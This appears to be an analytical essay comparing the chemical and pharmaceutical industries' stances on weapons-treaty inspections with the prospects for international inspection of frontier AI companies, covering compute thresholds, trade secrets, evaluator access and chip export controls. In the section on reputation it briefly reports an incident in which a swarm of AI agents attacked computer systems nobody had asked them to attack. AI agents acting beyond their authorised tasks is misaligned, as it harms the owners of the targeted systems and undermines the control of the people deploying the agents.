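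PhRMA's point about detection was also stronger for biological weapons than it would have been for chemical ones. An army needs tonnes of mustard gas, but a few kilograms of dried anthrax bacteria could make an effective weapon, and a 50-litre fermenter could produce a deadly arsenal in weeks. Vaccine makers grow dangerous organisms legitimately, so an inspector could find both the organism and the equipment without learning what the plant was for.

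The Federation of American Scientists, which campaigned for a stronger treaty, and PhRMA were closer than their argument made them seem. Both supported annual declarations and challenge investigations, but they had not yet agreed on routine visits.

After the Protocol failed, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, brought together experts from the drug and biotechnology industries to design ways of monitoring the biological treaty, including plans for trial inspections. The foreword to the CSIS report presents the chemical industry's work on the CWC as the model. The project is evidence that some industry experts thought monitoring could be compatible with trade secrets. But they were individual experts, and their plans did not commit any company to open its plants.

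### Why the United States rejected the Protocol

On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected the draft Protocol. It said the draft would not improve the ability to verify compliance or increase confidence in compliance, would do little to deter countries that wanted biological weapons, and would put "national security and confidential business information at risk" (quoted in Dando and Whitby, 2025).

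Protecting business secrets was therefore one of several reasons for opposing inspections. Tucker reports that the Departments of Defense, Energy and Commerce had favoured less intrusive inspections since the 1990s, partly to protect government laboratories' research on defences against biological weapons and other sensitive military work. Many Pentagon officials also thought that nobody could verify the biological treaty at all.

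Winzoski concludes in her thesis that the drug and biotechnology industry, though often blamed, played only a minor part in the American decision to reject the Protocol. Its indirect influence may have been larger, because companies wanted limits on access that would have made inspections less effective, and American officials then objected that the inspections would be ineffective. Even so, the officials had enough reasons of their own to reject the Protocol.

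### Which explanation fits both industries?

The chemical industry's greater influence on negotiations may explain part of the difference. The CMA had advised negotiators since 1978, whereas the White House largely excluded PhRMA and did not consult it on the American position of January 1998. Tucker thought this had created an antagonistic relationship that could endanger ratification. But that position already met PhRMA's main demand by ruling out random visits, and PhRMA still objected because it allowed visits to clear up doubts about a declaration. Earlier consultation might have produced more trust, but the insulin microbe would have been just as valuable.

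Trade also partly explains the difference. Chemical companies stood to lose sales if their country stayed outside the CWC. Drug companies faced no comparable settled penalty, since governments were still arguing in 1998 about whether the Protocol should affect trade at all. The threat of lost sales gave the CMA another reason to fight for ratification, but the CMA had supported the CWC before that threat arose.

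Reputation could explain both choices if inspections stood to improve the chemical industry's image and damage the drug industry's. The public already associated chemical companies with napalm and Agent Orange, so opening their plants could help to separate them from weapons. Drug companies were known for making medicines, and a visit from weapons inspectors could create suspicion. The weakness of this explanation is that a concern for reputation could have justified either choice in either industry.

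The most persuasive explanation is that the two industries differed in what they stood to lose from an inspection and in what it could establish. Chemical inspectors could check tonnages and test for listed chemicals while leaving most processes alone. Biological inspectors would have come closer to the companies' most valuable property and been less likely to get a clear answer. PhRMA could therefore support the chemical treaty and resist the biological one without contradicting itself. Two cases are too few to measure how much each cause contributed, though, because the industries differed in their secrets, public image and access to government all at once.

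### Did the support last?

American practice after 1997 was less cooperative than the CMA's campaign had promised. The Senate attached 28 conditions to its approval of the convention. One barred inspection samples from leaving the United States, and another required search warrants when a site refused entry. Krepon and colleagues warned that China, Russia and Iran might copy the ban on exporting samples, which would make it harder for the OPCW to resolve doubts. They trace the ban mainly to a concession by White House staff, so it is not good evidence that the chemical industry had changed its mind.

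The Senate had agreed that by late May 1997 it would consider the law applying the treaty to companies. Congress did not pass the law until October 1998, and the United States submitted its industry declarations only in 2000, about three years late. The government was mainly responsible for the delay, since it had to set the national rules first. But the delay left the industry's promise to accept routine inspections untested for three years in the country where the CMA had campaigned for them.

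Other governments also became more restrictive. The Arms Control Association's *The Chemical Weapons Convention: Has It Enhanced U.S. Security?* describes growing limits on inspectors, a financial crisis at the OPCW and member states' reluctance to request challenge inspections.

In 2008 the global chemical association, ICCA, still supported the treaty, but not more intensive routine inspections.

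## Does the chemical industry's example apply to AI companies?

### Who makes the comparison

Writers on AI governance often cite the CWC, but few mention that chemical companies supported it. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari appeal to the industry's role most directly, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, written after a research workshop in April 2026. They used a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties to work out what inspections a future AI treaty would need. They want a new inspectorate modelled on the OPCW, "especially for industry participation". They do not elaborate on that phrase, describe what the chemical associations did, or argue that AI companies would behave the same way.

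Most other writers cite only the treaty or the OPCW:

- *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) points to the American law of 1998 that applied the CWC to companies, as proof that a government can bind private firms to a treaty.
- *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) borrows the OPCW's methods. It proposes audits of large data centres, and challenge inspections where someone suspects a site of using more computing power than the rules allow.
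- Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, compare the OPCW with four other security arrangements and conclude that an AI agreement would need strong verification.
- Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, warns that the OPCW depends on powerful states for enforcement. Russia backed Syria after the OPCW found it in violation, and the UN Security Council took no tougher action.

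None of these arguments depends on companies having welcomed inspectors, since a treaty can also bind firms that dislike it. Belfield, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), treats the drug industry's lobbying against the BWC Protocol as a warning and concludes that data-centre inspections must not undermine trade secrets.

The hopeful argument therefore has to be pieced together. It would need roughly these premises:

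1. Companies that have lost public trust have a reason to accept outside checks.
2. Companies that cooperate early can shape the rules.
3. Inspectors can do their work without taking the companies' secrets.
4. Staying outside the system costs a company more than joining it.

### Have AI companies lost public trust?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks the public has turned against unregulated AI. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he describes "a remarkable public backlash" and writes that people are worried because the risks are real. He rejects the view, popular in the industry, that AI merely needs better marketing.

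Bad publicity also preceded the companies' most striking offer of access. In September 2026 a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction. According to *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (Ough, 2026), this prompted the loudest calls yet for the US government to intervene. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then promised to give outside evaluators desks and access badges at the company and to let them publish their main findings without its editorial control. Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expressed support within hours.

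The timing fits a concern for reputation, but also other motives. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gives as its reasons the speed of recent progress and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Ough suggests that the offer might also keep legislators from intervening. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) points out that Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion.

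A bigger problem with the parallel is that the public's fears about AI concern the product the companies sell. Monsanto and Dow wanted to separate their ordinary business from weapons, and an inspector who found no mustard gas helped them do it. An AI evaluator with a right to publish might instead confirm the public's fears, much as PhRMA expected visits from weapons inspectors to create suspicion about medicines.

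### Are they trying to shape the rules?

AI companies have supported regulation of their industry, and Anthropic's record is the easiest to follow. The company supported state laws in California, New York and Illinois that require AI developers to be more open about safety. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* goes further and proposes binding rules modelled on American aviation safety. Outside testers would examine every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and the government could block the release of dangerous ones. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) adds that legislation should also cover embedded evaluators and limits on the speed of AI development.

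This is more than the CMA volunteered in 1987, when it opposed any expansion of routine inspections. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei acknowledges that critics of Anthropic's advocacy accuse the company of "regulatory capture", in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Donald Rumsfeld suspected the CMA of something similar in 1997.

The charge is slightly stronger against Anthropic. A threshold based on computing power would spare small companies, just as the CWC's short reporting form spared most small chemical producers, but Karpf's complaint is about the leading company. He thinks Anthropic is winning the AI race, and a company that is ahead when everyone slows down may keep its lead. Amodei presents this as a benefit, saying that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Self-interest did not make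 the chemical industry's advice useless, though, so a better test is whether a company accepts rules that go against its interests.

The record on that test is mixed. *The World Has Arms Control Regimes, But AI Companies Are Not Answering* (Sofi, 2026) describes how Anthropic rewrote its voluntary safety policy in February 2026. Earlier versions had committed the company to pause development if it could not show adequate safety measures before its models crossed a capability threshold. The new version dropped that commitment, on the grounds that a pause by one company achieves little while its competitors carry on. The change is a good reason to distrust voluntary promises, but it is also consistent with wanting rules that bind everyone, which the chemical associations asked for in June 1991.

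The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 is also voluntary. According to Amodei, it advocates industry-wide steps similar to embedded evaluators. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the accord will need binding enforcement or federal oversight. An evaluator whom a company chooses to let in is also much less independent than an OPCW inspector, who answers to an international body and whom the company cannot dismiss.

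### National rules are not international inspections

Nearly everything the companies have offered so far is domestic. Amodei's legislation would be American law. His embedded evaluators would come from third parties such as METR, an organisation that tests frontier models. International coordination is the last step in his September plan, and he leaves it to governments, "to the extent this is possible". A company could support all of this and still refuse to admit an inspector from a foreign government. Opponents of the CWC made the same distinction. American chemical companies were used to domestic regulators, but the opponents were alarmed by the multinational teams.

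The strongest sign of support for international action is an open letter of 28 July 2026. It asks the US government to "support an international effort" to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, meaning the use of AI to build better AI. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down* reports that the first signatories came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The think tank IFP, which wants the United States and China to start preparing verification measures, says the total later passed 1,300.

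The distinction between employees' views and their employers' is unclear here, because chief executives and chief scientists were among those who signed, and AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) says that OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed the same message. That message is modest. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, notes that the letter asks for mechanisms to use later and does not ask anyone to slow down now. Fortune (2026) calls the letter's language careful and slightly vague, and connects this to the political climate. The Trump administration had spent the previous two months restricting new models, with few published rules. Anthropic had to suspend two of its models for several weeks, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of another.

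The closest chemical parallel to AI companies' current position is probably the CMA's general endorsement of a ban in 1978, which required little of it. Its commitment became credible later, when there was a draft treaty to argue over and member companies were hosting trial inspections. AI companies have no draft inspection treaty, so nobody knows how they would respond to one. The access Anthropic gives evaluators could become the equivalent of those trial inspections, if it lasts. Ough recalls that OpenAI announced a special safety unit in 2023 and dissolved it within a year.

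### What would the companies give up?

The CWC banned a product that chemical companies no longer sold, whereas limits on AI development would apply to AI companies' main product.

How much this matters depends on what an agreement restricts. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) examines a fairly light agreement, in which the United States and China would each declare in advance any training run (the computation that produces a new model) above a certain size and let the other side monitor it. Neither would have to stop building more powerful models. For a company, that is close to what a thiodiglycol producer does when it reports its expected output for the next year. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a far stricter agreement, which would move almost all AI chips into monitored facilities. No chemical association ever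 faced such a demand, so the industry's example is very little evidence of how AI companies would react to it.

Daley points out that even under a light agreement, advance warning appeals to both sides only if neither expects a small lead to become permanent. If being first in AI brings a lasting advantage, the leader loses by revealing what it is doing. Chemical producers had no comparable advantage at stake.

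The number of companies also affects what they would be agreeing to. The CWC covers thousands of American plants, but only a handful of companies train frontier models. That makes inspectors' work easier, and five chief executives can reach agreement more easily than 191 members of a trade association. But each AI company would have to expect scrutiny. The chemical associations accepted wide coverage knowing that few of their plants would be inspected in a given year, whereas Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose monitoring AI companies remotely and continuously, with visits to the most important sites as a second layer.

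### Commercial and military secrets in the same building

Managed access let a chemical company shield its secrets and still answer the inspectors' questions. Proposals for AI vary widely in how much they would let a company hide. Belfield suggests that inspectors visit only the largest clusters of chips and check randomly chosen racks to see whether anyone has tampered with remote monitoring equipment. This resembles the CWC's approach. AI Frontiers proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's AI companies. They could read internal messages, work logs, code and records of computer use, and question staff.

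AI Frontiers argues that inspectors would add little to the risk of AI companies losing secrets. Secrets already leak when employees change jobs and publish research, and foreign governments can bribe insiders or break into networks. The Office of Technology Assessment made a similar argument about chemical plants in 1993. But OPCW inspectors spend a few days at most in a commercial plant. A permanent right to read a rival's code would be more intrusive, and a company is unlikely to grant it just because a determined thief might get in anyway.

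Military secrets make AI companies harder to inspect. Daley points out that a single cluster of chips may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. An inspector who checks the size of a training run could also learn how quickly a country can mobilise computing power and which sites do national security work. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* mentions a report that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, for offensive cyber operations. If the report is right, a company that might one day host foreign inspectors has had staff involved in some of the country's most sensitive work.

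The chemical negotiations had this problem too, and American officials narrowed the associations' June 1991 proposal to protect military sites. They could do so because the sensitive facilities were mostly separate from the commercial plants. An AI agreement could not easily exempt military computing without also exempting much of what it was meant to cover.

The most developed answer is a technical scheme in *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues. They assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret purposes and that a treaty might have to cover those uses. Their scheme would install special-purpose verification hardware in data centres. A separate data centre, checked by both sides, would then test whether the rules had been followed without revealing the underlying work. They judge that compliance with rules for data centres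 cannot be verified today but could be within about five years of serious effort. Daley is more doubtful, and regards it as conjecture that anyone can prove compliance without letting a hostile state infer anything else.

### Can inspectors check what an AI system can do?

A chemical inspector can test for sarin, but Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that an AI inspector would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, because the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. They slightly overstate the contrast. Sarin has no civilian use, as they say, but the chemicals that bring inspectors into commercial plants generally have civilian uses, and CWC verification handles this by measuring quantities and checking where the chemicals go.

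AI inspections might use computing power as a threshold, as chemical inspections use tonnage. A large training run needs many chips and a great deal of electricity, and Daley accepts computing power as a reasonable thing to monitor for now. It will not stay reasonable indefinitely, because better methods let developers get more from the same computation, and some models gain new abilities from extra computation while answering questions, without a new training run. Ten tonnes of thiodiglycol makes about as much mustard gas today as it did in 1993, but a computing threshold could be out of date in a year or two, and somebody would have to keep renegotiating it.

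Staffing is another difficulty. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that inspectors at the OPCW and the International Atomic Energy Agency earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. American chemical companies feared that inspectors would come from their competitors and later return to them. AI companies would have more reason to fear the same thing because of the pay gap.

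No inspection system removes all doubt, so governments have to decide how much they can accept. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Neither number came from a technical calculation, and the talks failed to produce a complete ban. He expects the same dispute over AI, but there fear of spying would also lead each side to restrict access, which would leave more doubt, which opponents at home would use to demand more access. Company lawyers and lobbyists could get involved at any point. PhRMA wanted limits on visits, and American officials later complained that the visits would be ineffective, which looks like an early case of this pattern.

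### Access to chips as an incentive

The CWC restricts its members' trade with non-members, which gave American chemical companies a reason to fight for ratification in 1997. Chips are the obvious equivalent for AI. Few companies can make the most advanced chips, and AI Frontiers argues that audits of the main suppliers would let the United States and China estimate how many exist. Belfield suggests that export controls on chips could encourage states to join an international AI agency. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes a coalition of democracies that would share chips and chip-making equipment and deny them to adversaries. Other countries could join later if they met the coalition's standards.

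Cutting a country off from advanced chips is a stronger threat than the CWC's limits on trade in chemicals such as thiodiglycol. Thiodiglycol is not hard to make, but a country may need many years to replace the chips. Anthropic partly credits American export controls for the democracies' lead in computing power.

The threat of losing access to chips puts pressure on foreign governments and companies, above all in China, but much less on the American AI companies whose support the chemical precedent is supposed to predict. CMA members lobbied their own government to join the CWC because they stood to lose foreign customers if it stayed out. American AI companies are based in the country that imposes the chip controls, so they would probably still be able to buy chips if the United States declined to join an AI treaty, unless allied countries that supply parts or equipment decided to cut them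 off.

A trade restriction would give China a reason to join an inspection agreement only if joining ended the restriction. Amodei's September plan includes talks with China on AI safety while "holding the line on export controls", so China could agree to inspections and still not get the chips.

Lost sales would be closer to what motivated the CMA. Daley lists the suspension of market access among the possible penalties for breaking an AI agreement. If member countries went further and bought AI services only from companies that accepted inspection, an American developer would have the same reason to lobby the Senate as Monsanto had in 1997.
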